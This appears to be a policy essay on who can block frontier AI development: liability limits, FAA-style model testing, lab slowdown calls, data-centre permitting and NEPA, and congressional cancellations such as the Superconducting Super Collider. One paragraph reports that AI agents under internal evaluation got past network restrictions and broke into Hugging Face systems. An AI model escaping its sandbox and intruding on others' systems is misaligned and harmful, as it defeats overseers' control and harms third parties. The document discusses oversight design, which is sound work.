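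Even a perfect liability system would not close this gap, because shareholders can lose only what they put in. Weil notes that the largest harms AI might cause far exceed what AI companies are worth, and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a company worth $1 trillion caused a $16 trillion disaster, its shareholders would bear at most a sixteenth of the damage. They would lose no more than in a $1 trillion disaster, so they would have no financial reason to pay to keep the smaller disaster from becoming the larger one.

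Frontier AI therefore meets Flyvbjerg's condition on private capital many times over without anyone having judged whether it is safe for outsiders. He and his co-authors wanted financiers to take over the commercial risk so that the government could concentrate on safety, the environment and the use of public funds.

Compulsory insurance would shift some of the outsiders' risk to insurers, who have their own money at stake. Weil expects insurers to price the reasonably likely harms well, and thinks many of the precautions against those harms, such as better security against model theft, would also make a catastrophe less likely. But a claim in the trillions would bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer, so the insurer has little more reason than a paid auditor to worry about a catastrophe. Among other remedies, Weil proposes making every frontier developer pay a share when any of them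 causes a catastrophe, as American law already does with nuclear reactors. He also wants public oversight of the risks that insurance premiums don't cover.

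## The case for a public veto over models, whoever pays

A third group of writers thinks a public body should be able to block a dangerous model, whether Congress, a bank or Google's customers paid for it. They think the danger of frontier AI lies in what a model can do and how people use it, so they would not rely on a budget vote or investors to stop a dangerous project.

### Testing models like aircraft

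The most detailed proposal is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, who heads a company that would be subject to the rules he proposes. He compares frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if they are made badly. He wants rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. A qualified outsider would test any model that took more than a set amount of computing to train for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the model's release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also wants a body to review models before launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

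Amodei would confine the veto to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism. This partly answers Ball's fear of lobbying by threatened professions. But nobody could then block a model for destroying jobs, helping the police watch people or making a few owners too powerful, the complaints that most critics of private finance start from. Amodei proposes wage insurance and taxes to deal with lost jobs instead. Officials and testers would hold the veto, and voters would influence it only by electing the politicians who oversee them.

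A check at release can also come too late. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally got past network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has three unreleased models, the newest of which scores 186.3 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities, against 179.4 for its best public model. A rule that covers only releases would let the company use that newest model for its own research without asking anyone.

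Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that regulators should step in before a model is trained, as well as deciding whether it can be released. At first they would require a risk assessment before each large training run. Later, the run itself might need their approval, as rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments already do.

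### Whether anyone has used the stop

A law can give someone the power to refuse without making it likely that they will. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and which named person is responsible for letting it go ahead?
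2. Which outsiders check that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens if AI builds new AI faster than people can check it?

An acceptable answer includes a name, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop the model that someone has used or tested under independent observation. An organisation that has neither used nor tested one must say so. Credit Suisse shows why supporters of a public veto insist on this. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

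The test could be unfair to a regulator that gets its way through threats alone, as Immergut's Swiss lobbies often did. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly allow for this. They accept a rehearsal in place of a real stop, and they think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops.

Rosenbacke and colleagues know of no laboratory that has said who outside the company can stop anything. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that a bank doesn't control its supervisor's pay, and that the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order. An evaluator can only look and publish, and even what it publishes can be restricted. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),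 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, states its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a supervisor that the laboratories would pay through a common fund. It could halt very large training runs, releases of very capable models, and the use of agents outside a closed test environment. For now, its authors ask laboratories only to publish their answers. The supervisor would get its powers later by contract. Because a company could withdraw from that contract just when a stop would hurt it most, the authors accept that lasting oversight needs a law. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

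Their questions apply to state projects too. Military AI projects are the least likely to have a public record, but the legislature can attach the questions when it votes on their funding.

### The call to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face break-in suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. Altman agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details were unsettled.

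They also said that none of them could slow the field alone. A laboratory that pauses while its rivals continue may fall behind without making anyone safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem. Fortune reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories had asked the US government in July to help build the tools for a slowdown. Amodei thinks companies in democracies should agree on limits, but that some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult without the government's support.

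No single laboratory is a veto player by Tsebelis's test, because the field can move on without its consent, but each can still slow its own work. According to 机器之心, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. Amodei does write that a coordinated slowdown would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that benefits the leading company most. Karpf's suspicion may be right, but it is a reason to give the veto to someone outside the industry.

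The laboratory heads were not asking for a power to end frontier AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legal speed limits and calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". The US government has been even more reluctant. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Trump administration's reply: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The White House has since endorsed evaluators inside laboratories, but officials who mainly want to beat China are unlikely to refuse a powerful American model. Their reluctance is the hardest problem for anyone who wants a public veto over models, and a well-drafted law won't solve it.

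The source of the money also matters more here than these writers usually allow. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have bet on speed and won't let the companies slow down. They may overstate this, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers with its existing models. But shareholders who paid for rapid growth would have reason to oppose a slowdown, and a programme funded by yearly appropriations has no such shareholders.

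### Whether blocking buildings would stop models

In their July 2026 essay *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier and Sanders worry that fights over data centres distract people from the power of the companies. They think the objections to noise, land use and electricity prices are legitimate. But the companies can overcome local protest at the sites that matter to them and accept losing many others. Campaigns seem to work best against speculative proposals that might never have gone ahead. Officials in Saline Township, a town of 3,000 people, voted against Oracle's campus, but the developers sued and the settlement let them build.

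Amodei also sees the hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic worries. He agrees on little else with Schneier and Sanders, who regard the companies' campaigns over "AI safety" as mostly marketing and want state regulation, a tax on AI computing and publicly controlled AI. They support the claim that buildings are the wrong target, but not the proposal for an FAA for models.

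The technical evidence for their claim became stronger in December, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published figures on improvements in the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He credits most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in a single training run.

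A run of that size doesn't need a giant new campus. It is about 2,000 times smaller than the largest run Berg and Ho thought possible by the end of 2027, so about 13,500 H100 chips, drawing less than 4 megawatts, could finish it in the same time. The large companies already own far more chips than that, and a ban on new data centres would leave those chips running.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring computing. Another member replied that Anthropic's largest models had probably used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the best models still need larger training runs, though not necessarily a new building.

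The final run is also only part of what a laboratory computes. Researchers need chips for experiments, for producing training data and for further training after the first stage, and Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to measure how much it matters. METR had attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli replies that faster researchers need more chips to test their ideas on, so Anthropic would have had good reason to supply them. Once he counts those extra chips separately, AI's own share falls below half. One version of his model, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, is:

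progress in software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If labour stays the same, halving research computing slows progress by about 27%, and cutting it by a tenth slows progress by less than 5%. But AI researchers also run on chips, so a shortage that cut both labour and computing by a tenth would slow progress by a tenth. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, although Tadepalli says his main result doesn't depend on this equation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that some algorithms help only in large training runs, so a shortage of chips could also hold back better algorithms. He expects that effect to be small.

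Refusing sites for data centres could slow frontier AI if refusals were common enough to make chips scarce, but a few counties can't do that. Even if chips became scarce, companies would decide how to use them, and they could cut service to customers before research. Blocking data centres could slow the whole industry, but it can't single out a dangerous model.

The same evidence is also a problem for model approval, because regulators have used the amount of computing used in training to decide which models to check. Belfield supported this approach because nobody knows what a model can do until after training, but a very large run is visible beforehand. He conceded that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that the threshold of 10^26 operations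 in California's and New York's laws can miss capable models and left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations instead, which would help for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 10^25 in about 15 months.

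Regulators could measure capability directly, but that is difficult too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this misses what later training adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on the capability index against o3's 149, so such a limit could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and of how much AI speeds up research. The regulator would need people inside the laboratory, since the strongest models may never be released.

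### Six questions on which the views part

The three views rest partly on different values, but they also make different claims about what has happened. Evidence could settle much of the disagreement on six points:

1. **Which powers to refuse does the public lose when a company pays instead of the state?** If the budget vote is the only one, the complaint about private finance is narrower than its authors suggest.
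2. **How often have legislatures, courts or agencies stopped state-funded projects for good?** A veto that officials almost never used would be a small loss.
3. **Has a county, state or utility commission kept an AI data centre from being built anywhere, or only moved it?** Taylor and Levin need such refusals to give the public real leverage over the companies.
4. **Have lenders, shareholders or directors ever stopped a frontier AI project because it endangered outsiders?** Refusing one that looked unprofitable would show only that they protect their own money.
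5. **When companies built the railways and the power and telephone networks, could the public refuse them beforehand?** The alternative is that it won control over prices and service only after construction.
6. **Has any government stopped a frontier model from being trained, used or released, and did the stop last?** Without a case or a realistic test, the public veto over models remains a proposal.

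## Which public checks disappear when the money is private

Suppose someone wants to build a one-gigawatt campus of AI data centres. The US Department of Energy, whose national laboratories already run some of the world's largest supercomputers, could build it with public money. A company could build it on private land with its own cash and loans. The buildings and chips would be the same, so comparing the two projects shows which of the public's powers to refuse disappear when a company pays.

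If the campus costs $40 billion, including chips, that is about 20 days of spending by the four largest hyperscalers. It is also most of the Energy Department's annual budget, which has lately been around $50 billion. Running at full power all year, the campus would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a report for Congress (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), puts the total used by all American data centres in 2024 at 192 terawatt-hours, so the campus would use 4.6% of that amount.

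### If the Energy Department builds it

Congress normally passes one law to authorise a programme and another, usually every year, to fund it. The funding law matters more, because Congress often funds programmes whose authorisation has lapsed. Two-thirds of each chamber can override the president's veto of either law.

Inside the department, the campus would need five more approvals under the Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), an August order that covers most building projects above $50 million. Officials decide in turn:

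1. whether the department needs the facility;
2. which design or site to choose, and roughly what it will cost;
3. the budget, schedule and scope that the builders must keep to;
4. whether construction can start;
5. whether the facility can start operating.

The department calls these "critical decisions". Until officials make one, the project can't enter its next phase or commit money to it.

| Gate | Who can refuse | On what grounds | Does the power recur? |
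|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising law | House, Senate or president | Any | When the law expires or needs changing |
| Appropriations | House, Senate or president | Any | Usually every year |
| Critical decisions | A senior department official | Need, cost, readiness, safety | At each of the five stages |
| Federal environmental review | Nobody, though a court can cancel an approval until the department repairs the study | A missing or careless study | When the project changes substantially |
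| Competitive procurement | Nobody, though losing bidders can hold up a contract | Broken bidding rules | With each contract |
| Air and water permits | Usually a state agency | Pollution limits | When operating permits come up for renewal |
| Grid connection | A utility can make the campus wait | Risk of power shortages | When the campus needs more power |
| Records requests | Nobody | – | At any time |
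| Audits | Nobody | – | At any time |

Most of these checks let outsiders see the project or slow it down. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, and the protest usually pauses the contract for up to 100 days. Anyone can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, although officials can withhold classified material and trade secrets. The GAO and the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can report that the project is late or badly run, but they can't stop it.

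Reports on a publicly funded project matter because Congress votes on its funding each year. A committee that learns of a cost overrun in March may be deciding on the next year's money by summer. Congress ended the Superconducting Super Collider, a partly built particle accelerator in Texas, by refusing to keep paying for it. Congress can also reduce its own control by approving several years of funding at once.

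The department's own approvals are a weaker check. The officials who give them work for the president, so by Tsebelis's reasoning they add no constraint if the president wants the campus and they agree. The deputy secretary can also exempt projects from the order. The contractors who run the national laboratories can take over many projects that cost less than $300 million, and some larger ones that carry little risk. A $40 billion campus would be a poor candidate for that, but the department could avoid the five stages more simply by giving a company a grant to build it, since the order doesn't cover grants.

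### If a company builds it

The company doesn't need a vote in Congress. It deals mostly with state and local officials, because a data centre occupies a single site and American law leaves most decisions about such sites to those officials.

| Gate | Who can refuse | On what grounds | Does the power recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | A city or county board | Land use, noise, traffic | If the company expands or changes the plan |
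| Federal environmental review | Nobody, and it applies only if the campus needs a federal permit, land or money | A missing or careless study | With each new federal decision |
| Air permits | Usually a state agency | Pollution limits | At least every five years for large polluters |
| Water permits | A state agency or the Army Corps of Engineers | Harm to rivers and wetlands, limits on withdrawals | When discharge permits come up for renewal |
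| Grid connection | A utility can make the campus wait; a utility commission can refuse the new plants it needs | Risk of power shortages, cost to other customers | When the campus needs more power |
| Tax breaks | A legislature or council can refuse the money, but not the campus | Any | Often one vote covers many years |
| Securities disclosure | The Securities and Exchange Commission can hold up some public sales of shares and bonds | Missing or misleading information | With each sale |
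| The company's board | The directors | Any business reason | At any time |

Local zoning gives the public a veto over private campuses that it usually lacks over federal ones. Federal facilities are generally exempt, the AI Now Institute notes, so a county board that could turn away Meta could not turn away the Energy Department. Public projects can still meet local opposition. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that residents of Ypsilanti Township in Michigan have been fighting a data centre that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory want to build there.

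State legislators can take away local governments' veto over data centres. West Virginia now forbids counties and towns from limiting them "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. In some other states, an energy commission decides where large electricity users can connect to the grid, which gives it a say over where they build.

The air permits a data centre needs depend on what it burns on site. Most data centres take power from the grid and keep diesel generators for emergencies, so they pollute too little to need the stricter permits. Virginia had more than 660 data centres in November 2025 but only 184 of the air permits that polluters need before building, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). A gigawatt campus with its own gas turbines would need both a construction permit and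 an operating permit that lasts at most five years.

A utility studies whether a new customer would overload the system on the hottest and coldest days. If it would, the customer waits until the utility has built more plants or lines, which takes several years longer than building a data centre. The utility can only delay the customer, because it has a duty to serve everyone in its territory. A company can avoid some of the wait by building its own power plant. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry count in which a quarter of planned data-centre capacity would take this route, though only about 2% of the announced plants were running by mid-2026.

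Outsiders also learn less about the private campus. The Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies, so residents can't use it to get a company's records. They can request records from the local officials who deal with the company, but those officials have often signed nondisclosure agreements. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) reports that city, county and utility officials in Hermantown, Minnesota, discussed a Microsoft data centre for more than a year before residents learned of it from public records.

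Securities law makes listed companies tell investors about the risks to their money. Tran mentions a $27 billion data-centre deal that Meta's auditor flagged as a "critical audit matter", meaning the accounts depended on unusually difficult judgements. The warning helped investors, but it gave neighbours no information about noise or water, and the auditor had no power to stop the deal.

Of the public checks that the company avoids, only the votes in Congress and the department's staged approvals gave anyone the power to refuse. Bidding rules, records requests, audits and federal environmental review gave people information, a hearing or a delay. The company's own board does roughly what the staged approvals did, so the complaint about private finance is mostly about the loss of Congress's power to refuse.

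Congress can refuse to fund a public AI campus for any reason, and because the campus needs money for staff and electricity after it opens, Congress can refuse again every year that it runs. A county board that rules on a private campus has to give reasons connected to the land, and it decides once. The board also represents only its own county, while people all over the country may feel the effects of the models the company trains there.

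### When a private campus needs a federal review

NEPA, the law behind federal environmental review, applies to what federal agencies do. If the company needs no federal permit, land or money, there is no federal review, however big the campus is. Where an agency is involved, the U.S. Code has it work through four questions:

1. Is the agency making a final decision, such as issuing a permit?
2. Is that decision a "major Federal action", meaning one over which the agency has substantial control and responsibility?
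3. Does it belong to a type of action that the agency has already found to be normally harmless? If so, it falls under a "categorical exclusion" and needs no study.
4. Could it have significant effects on the environment? If so, the agency must write a full environmental impact statement. If not, or if nobody knows, a shorter assessment will do.

The Energy Department's own campus would almost certainly need the full environmental impact statement. The company's campus might need a NEPA review if it filled in wetlands, leased federal land, relied on a new nuclear reactor or needed a gas pipeline that crossed state lines. A state air permit doesn't trigger a NEPA review, even though the state is enforcing a federal law. Some states have their own versions of NEPA, and a list of data-centre approvals on the legal publishing site LexBlog includes California's. California's law covers private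 projects that need a state or local permit, and it is stricter than NEPA because officials must also reduce serious harm where feasible.

The federal law once covered more private projects. An older regulation, which Casemine reproduces, counted projects "entirely or partly financed, assisted, conducted, regulated, or approved by federal agencies". The regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) excluded private projects with minimal federal funding or involvement, along with loans and guarantees where the agency had too little control over how the borrower used the money. In June 2023 Congress wrote similar exclusions into the statute, so a president can't remove them by changing a regulation. Congress also let the agency carrying out an action decide whether it has enough control for the law to apply.

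### What the Supreme Court changed

In May 2025 the Supreme Court limited what an environmental review must cover, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. According to Law Week Colorado's *Supreme Court Reinstates Approval of Uinta Basin Railway*, the federal rail regulator held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and wrote a 3,600-page statement. The regulator noted that the line would lead to more oil drilling at one end and more refining at the other, but did not fully analyse either.

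An appeals court cancelled the approval for that reason. All eight participating justices disagreed. Five of them held that an agency need not study separate projects that its decision makes possible, even foreseeable ones, and that courts should defer heavily to an agency's choices about what to study. The other three agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the regulator could not legally have rejected the railway because of the oil it would carry, so it didn't need to study the oil's effects.

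*Seven County* could matter for the private campus even where a federal agency is involved. Suppose the company needs an interstate gas pipeline, which requires approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Environmental groups might want the commission to study the data centre that will burn the gas, but under that ruling the commission could probably treat the campus as a separate project and study only the pipeline.

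The ruling also makes delay less likely. *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (Hite, 2025) reports that courts ordinarily cancel an approval when an agency has skipped its review, and that orders directly halting construction are rarer. But a court can now more easily leave an approval in place while the agency repairs a faulty study, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. An article on the legal site Mondaq reports that lower courts have largely followed the ruling, with an exception in a case against the Forest Service.

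How much the public has lost depends on whether NEPA ever worked as a veto. Officially it did not, but supporters of the ruling think lower courts had made it one in practice. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that some courts turned a procedural duty into a powerful tool for defeating projects, though it also notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger. If Cato is right about the lower courts, opponents of large projects have lost something close to a veto over public projects as well as private ones. An Energy Department campus, for example, would now get a narrower study than it would have ten years ago.

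### Half the cost, and still no review

In July 2025 President Trump told agencies to read the law even more narrowly. His executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), requires them to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not give them substantial control over it. A $19 billion federal loan towards the $40 billion campus would therefore not normally trigger a review.

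A court might disagree. A president can't change a statute by executive order, and since 2024 judges have decided for themselves what statutes mean. It would be hard to call $19 billion "minimal" funding. The government would answer that Congress excluded loans of any size, as long as the agency lacks control over how the borrower uses the money. The outcome of a lawsuit would then depend on the conditions of the loan, since a lender that can approve budgets and halt payments has a good deal of control.

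The order also tells agencies to look for categorical exclusions that would suit data centres, and tells the Army to consider a standard nationwide permit for building them near water. It directs the Interior and Energy Departments to offer federal sites. A company on federal land might also be exempt from local zoning, although AI Now describes the exemption as one for public infrastructure, and it is less certain that a private tenant would qualify. If the company did qualify, and its lease fell under a categorical exclusion, it would need neither county zoning approval nor a full federal environmental study.

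In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House openly lists "dramatically reducing NEPA's impact on critical infrastructure projects" among the successes that will help data centres.

### Public money without a yearly vote

The company's campus may still use a good deal of public money. Texas exempts qualifying data centres from its sales tax. Ruddock cites a projection by Good Jobs First, which tracks business subsidies, that the exemption will cost about $3.3 billion. If 80% of the campus's $40 billion went on chips and other equipment, and all of it qualified, the company would save about $2 billion at the state's 6.25% rate. It could save again when it replaced the chips.

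Texas legislators could have refused the exemption when they voted on it. But they voted on a general rule, and a company that meets the conditions gets the exemption without a further vote on its project. The larger difference from a budget is that a tax exemption usually continues until both chambers and the governor agree to end it, so one chamber can preserve it by doing nothing. An appropriation runs out unless both chambers and the executive renew it, which lets one chamber end a programme by withholding its approval.

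Voters can also find it hard to tell who has the power to change such a rule. James Talarico campaigned on ending the Texas exemption and in November won a seat in the US Senate, which doesn't set Texas's sales tax.

Federal loan guarantees are another way for the public to take on financial risk without a vote. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the government could provide a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". After critics attacked the idea online, she said she had meant that government and the private sector must each help build industrial capacity, according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres.

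Since the early 1990s, Congress has budgeted for most federal guarantees based on the losses officials expect. If the government guaranteed $19 billion of the campus's debt and officials expected to lose 5% of it, Congress would have to provide only $950 million. In some programmes the borrower pays the expected loss, and Congress only limits the total lending. If the company failed, the Treasury would pay the lenders without a new vote in Congress.

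Congress would therefore still have a veto, but only over a twentieth of the risk, and that fraction would depend on a forecast by officials who might want the project built. Flyvbjerg's complaint about flattering estimates applies here too. If the officials forecast 2% instead of 5%, the same guarantee would appear to cost $380 million.

The July 2025 order tells the Commerce Department to start an initiative offering guarantees like this, along with loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output. Our campus would qualify easily, since a company needs to commit only $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of demand. Trump can't use the order to spend money Congress hasn't made available. But he can direct existing funds to data centres, as with the Three Mile Island loan, without Congress voting on each project.

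The Brookings article recommends attaching obligations to any such help, above all a duty to give competitors fair access to the computing. These obligations would give the public something in return for its risk, but they would not let anyone refuse the campus.

### Whether the model should be trained

A county board can reject the company's campus because of the noise, and a state agency can refuse a permit because of the turbines, but neither can refuse because of the models the company will train there. The Energy Department's own approval process would add little. The official who makes the first critical decision asks whether the department needs the facility, which could include asking what it is for, but none of the five stages requires anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe. The environmental study could also leave out the models, since an agency that doesn't have to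 study the refineries at the end of its railway is very unlikely to have to study AI models.

Congress is the exception, because it can refuse funding for any reason, including what the researchers intend to do. Since 1996 it has included a ban in the yearly health budget on federal money for research that destroys human embryos. The ban doesn't apply to private money, so privately funded laboratories could continue such research wherever state law allowed it.

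Zoning decisions and air permits for data centers also come too early to catch a dangerous model. A training run big enough for most of this year's Claude models draws about 4 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt campus could power around 250 at once. The company would not need a new zoning decision or air permit for any of them. If the Energy Department ran the campus, it would not need a new permit either, but it would have to ask Congress for the next year's funding, and a member could ask what it was training.

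## How vetoes have worked in state-funded projects

When a company pays for an AI campus, the main power the public loses is Congress's yearly chance to refuse money. Congress has used that power to end a few large projects permanently. The best documented is the Superconducting Super Collider, which was designed to smash beams of protons together in a 54-mile circular tunnel under Texas.

### Four years of votes on the Super Collider

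The Reagan administration launched the collider in the 1980s to restore American leadership in particle physics. Early estimates put the cost at a little over $4 billion. By 1989 the estimate was $5.9 billion, and a senior Energy Department official promised to build the machine for that sum or not at all. By October 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary would say only that it would cost somewhat less than $11 billion, according to *Looking Back* (1993), which the American Institute of Physics published days after the project ended. The cost rose partly because engineers widened the opening in the collider's magnets after Congress had received the design, according to speakers at a session reported by the American Physical Society.

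Support in the House collapsed as the estimate rose.

| Vote | To continue | To stop |
|---|---|---|
| House, 1989 | 331 | 92 |
| House, 1992 | 181 | 232 |
| House, June 1993 | 150 | 280 |
| Senate, September 1993 | 57 | 42 |
| House, October 1993 | 143 | 282 |

The House's 1992 vote against the collider didn't stop it, because the money was one item in a bill that also paid for dams, dredging and nuclear weapons work. When the chambers pass different versions of a bill, a conference committee with members from each writes a common text, and in 1992 the Senate's negotiators restored the collider's funding. Both chambers then usually have to accept or reject the whole bill, which makes it hard to refuse a single project.

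The same thing nearly happened in 1993. The House voted in June to end the collider, but AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) warned that the House's negotiators would probably all support it. AIP's *Back from the Precipice* (1993) reported that the Senate voted in September to keep it. The conference committee, which had excluded the critics, then funded it in full.

This time the opponents found a way to vote on the collider alone. AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993) describes how John Myers, a Republican who supported the collider, tried to send the bill back to the committee without instructions. The House refused by 264 to 159. That let Jim Slattery, a Kansas Democrat, propose sending it back with an order to end the collider, and the House agreed by 282 to 143. Two days later the negotiators gave in. The $640 million that the Clinton administration had wanted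 for another year of construction went to shutting the project down, according to the Associated Press's *Congress Pulls the Plug on Super Collider*. By then the collider had cost about $2 billion and was one-fifth complete, with 11 miles of the tunnel dug.

Because the House voted on the collider every year, it could change its mind once it knew more, which a single approval in 1989 would not have allowed. But 16 months passed between the first vote against the collider and the last.

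### What members objected to

The collider's opponents objected mainly to its cost, and almost nobody claimed that it would hurt anyone. "This vote, in one word, is about money, and a lot of it," Slattery told the House in June, in a debate excerpted in AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993). Fred Upton of Michigan called it "a want, not a need" at a time when the country was borrowing a billion dollars a day. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican who helped lead the opposition, said it was good science that the country couldn't afford. He also complained that it would take money from other research when federal agencies were already turning down more than two-thirds of grant applications, which was the closest anyone came to alleging harm.

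*Looking Back* lists nine reasons for the cancellation, including the deficit, the shortage of foreign contributions and bad management. None of the nine is a danger to the public. The collider's managers had no accounting system that could track their spending accurately. Of the 113 first-year House members who voted on the collider, 81 voted against it. Many had campaigned on cutting spending and knew little about the project.

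The rising cost doesn't fully explain the result, because other expensive machines have survived large increases. One speaker at the APS session said that large physics projects had doubled in cost during design and still got the money to finish. The cost of Europe's rival machine, the Large Hadron Collider, rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs to more than 4.3 billion, and it went on to find the Higgs boson. Riordan (2016), a physicist and historian who co-wrote a book on the Texas project, attributes much of the difference to who was in charge. A council of governments oversees CERN, which built the European machine, and usually decides by consensus. CERN's managers never faced an annual vote on whether to cancel the collider.

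Riordan also thinks the yearly votes made the American collider more expensive. Congress usually approved less than the requested funding, which delayed the work and raised the final cost. The public's veto may therefore have caused part of the overrun that members of Congress cited as their reason for refusing to fund the project.

The space station's survival shows how much jobs mattered. The House kept the station by a single vote in June 1993, the same week it voted against the collider. The station had many of the same problems and would cost far more, but it supported many more jobs, in many more places. A spokesman for the collider's laboratory said that his project was big enough for critics to notice but too small for its jobs to protect it. A public AI programme that bought chips, power plants and buildings in dozens of states would be protected in the same way as the station, so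 the largest programmes may be the hardest for Congress to stop.

### A noisy airliner and a dangerous reactor

Congress paid more attention to bystanders when it ended the American supersonic airliner program. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the federal government to helping industry build the aircraft. Boeing won the design competition, and the government agreed to pay most of the cost of the prototypes. Opponents said the aircraft's sonic booms would disturb people beneath its route, that it would be unbearably loud near airports and that its exhaust might damage the upper atmosphere. Prominent economists said it was a bad use of public money. In March 1971 both chambers voted to end the funding, the Senate by 51 to 46, and in May the Senate defeated an attempt to revive the project.

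Most of the people who would have heard the sonic booms would never have bought a ticket, so this vote is the closest Congress has come to the kind of refusal that critics of private AI want. But the vote doesn't show how many members cared about the noise and how many cared about the cost, since either was reason enough to vote no.

The vote also stopped the aircraft only because Boeing and the airlines weren't willing to finance it by themselves. If investors had been as keen on supersonic travel as they now are on AI, Congress would have ended the subsidy and Boeing would have carried on. A separate rule protected people on the ground. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying at supersonic speed over American land. The ban also applied to the Anglo-French Concorde, which American taxpayers hadn't funded.

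In 1977 President Carter tried to cancel the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee. The reactor was designed to make more plutonium than it used, and Carter warned that a trade in plutonium could help other countries build nuclear weapons. Congress kept funding it for six more years. The Senate refused further funding in 1983, by 56 to 40, after the expected cost had risen to several times the original estimate and cheap uranium had removed much of the need for the reactor.

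A few famous cancellations can't show how often Congress refuses a project. But objections to cost ended the collider, which was not opposed as dangerous, and the reactor, which had survived arguments about danger. Both kinds of objection helped end the airliner. Congress would probably be more likely to stop a dangerous AI programme if the programme were also over budget.

### The bomb that Congress paid for

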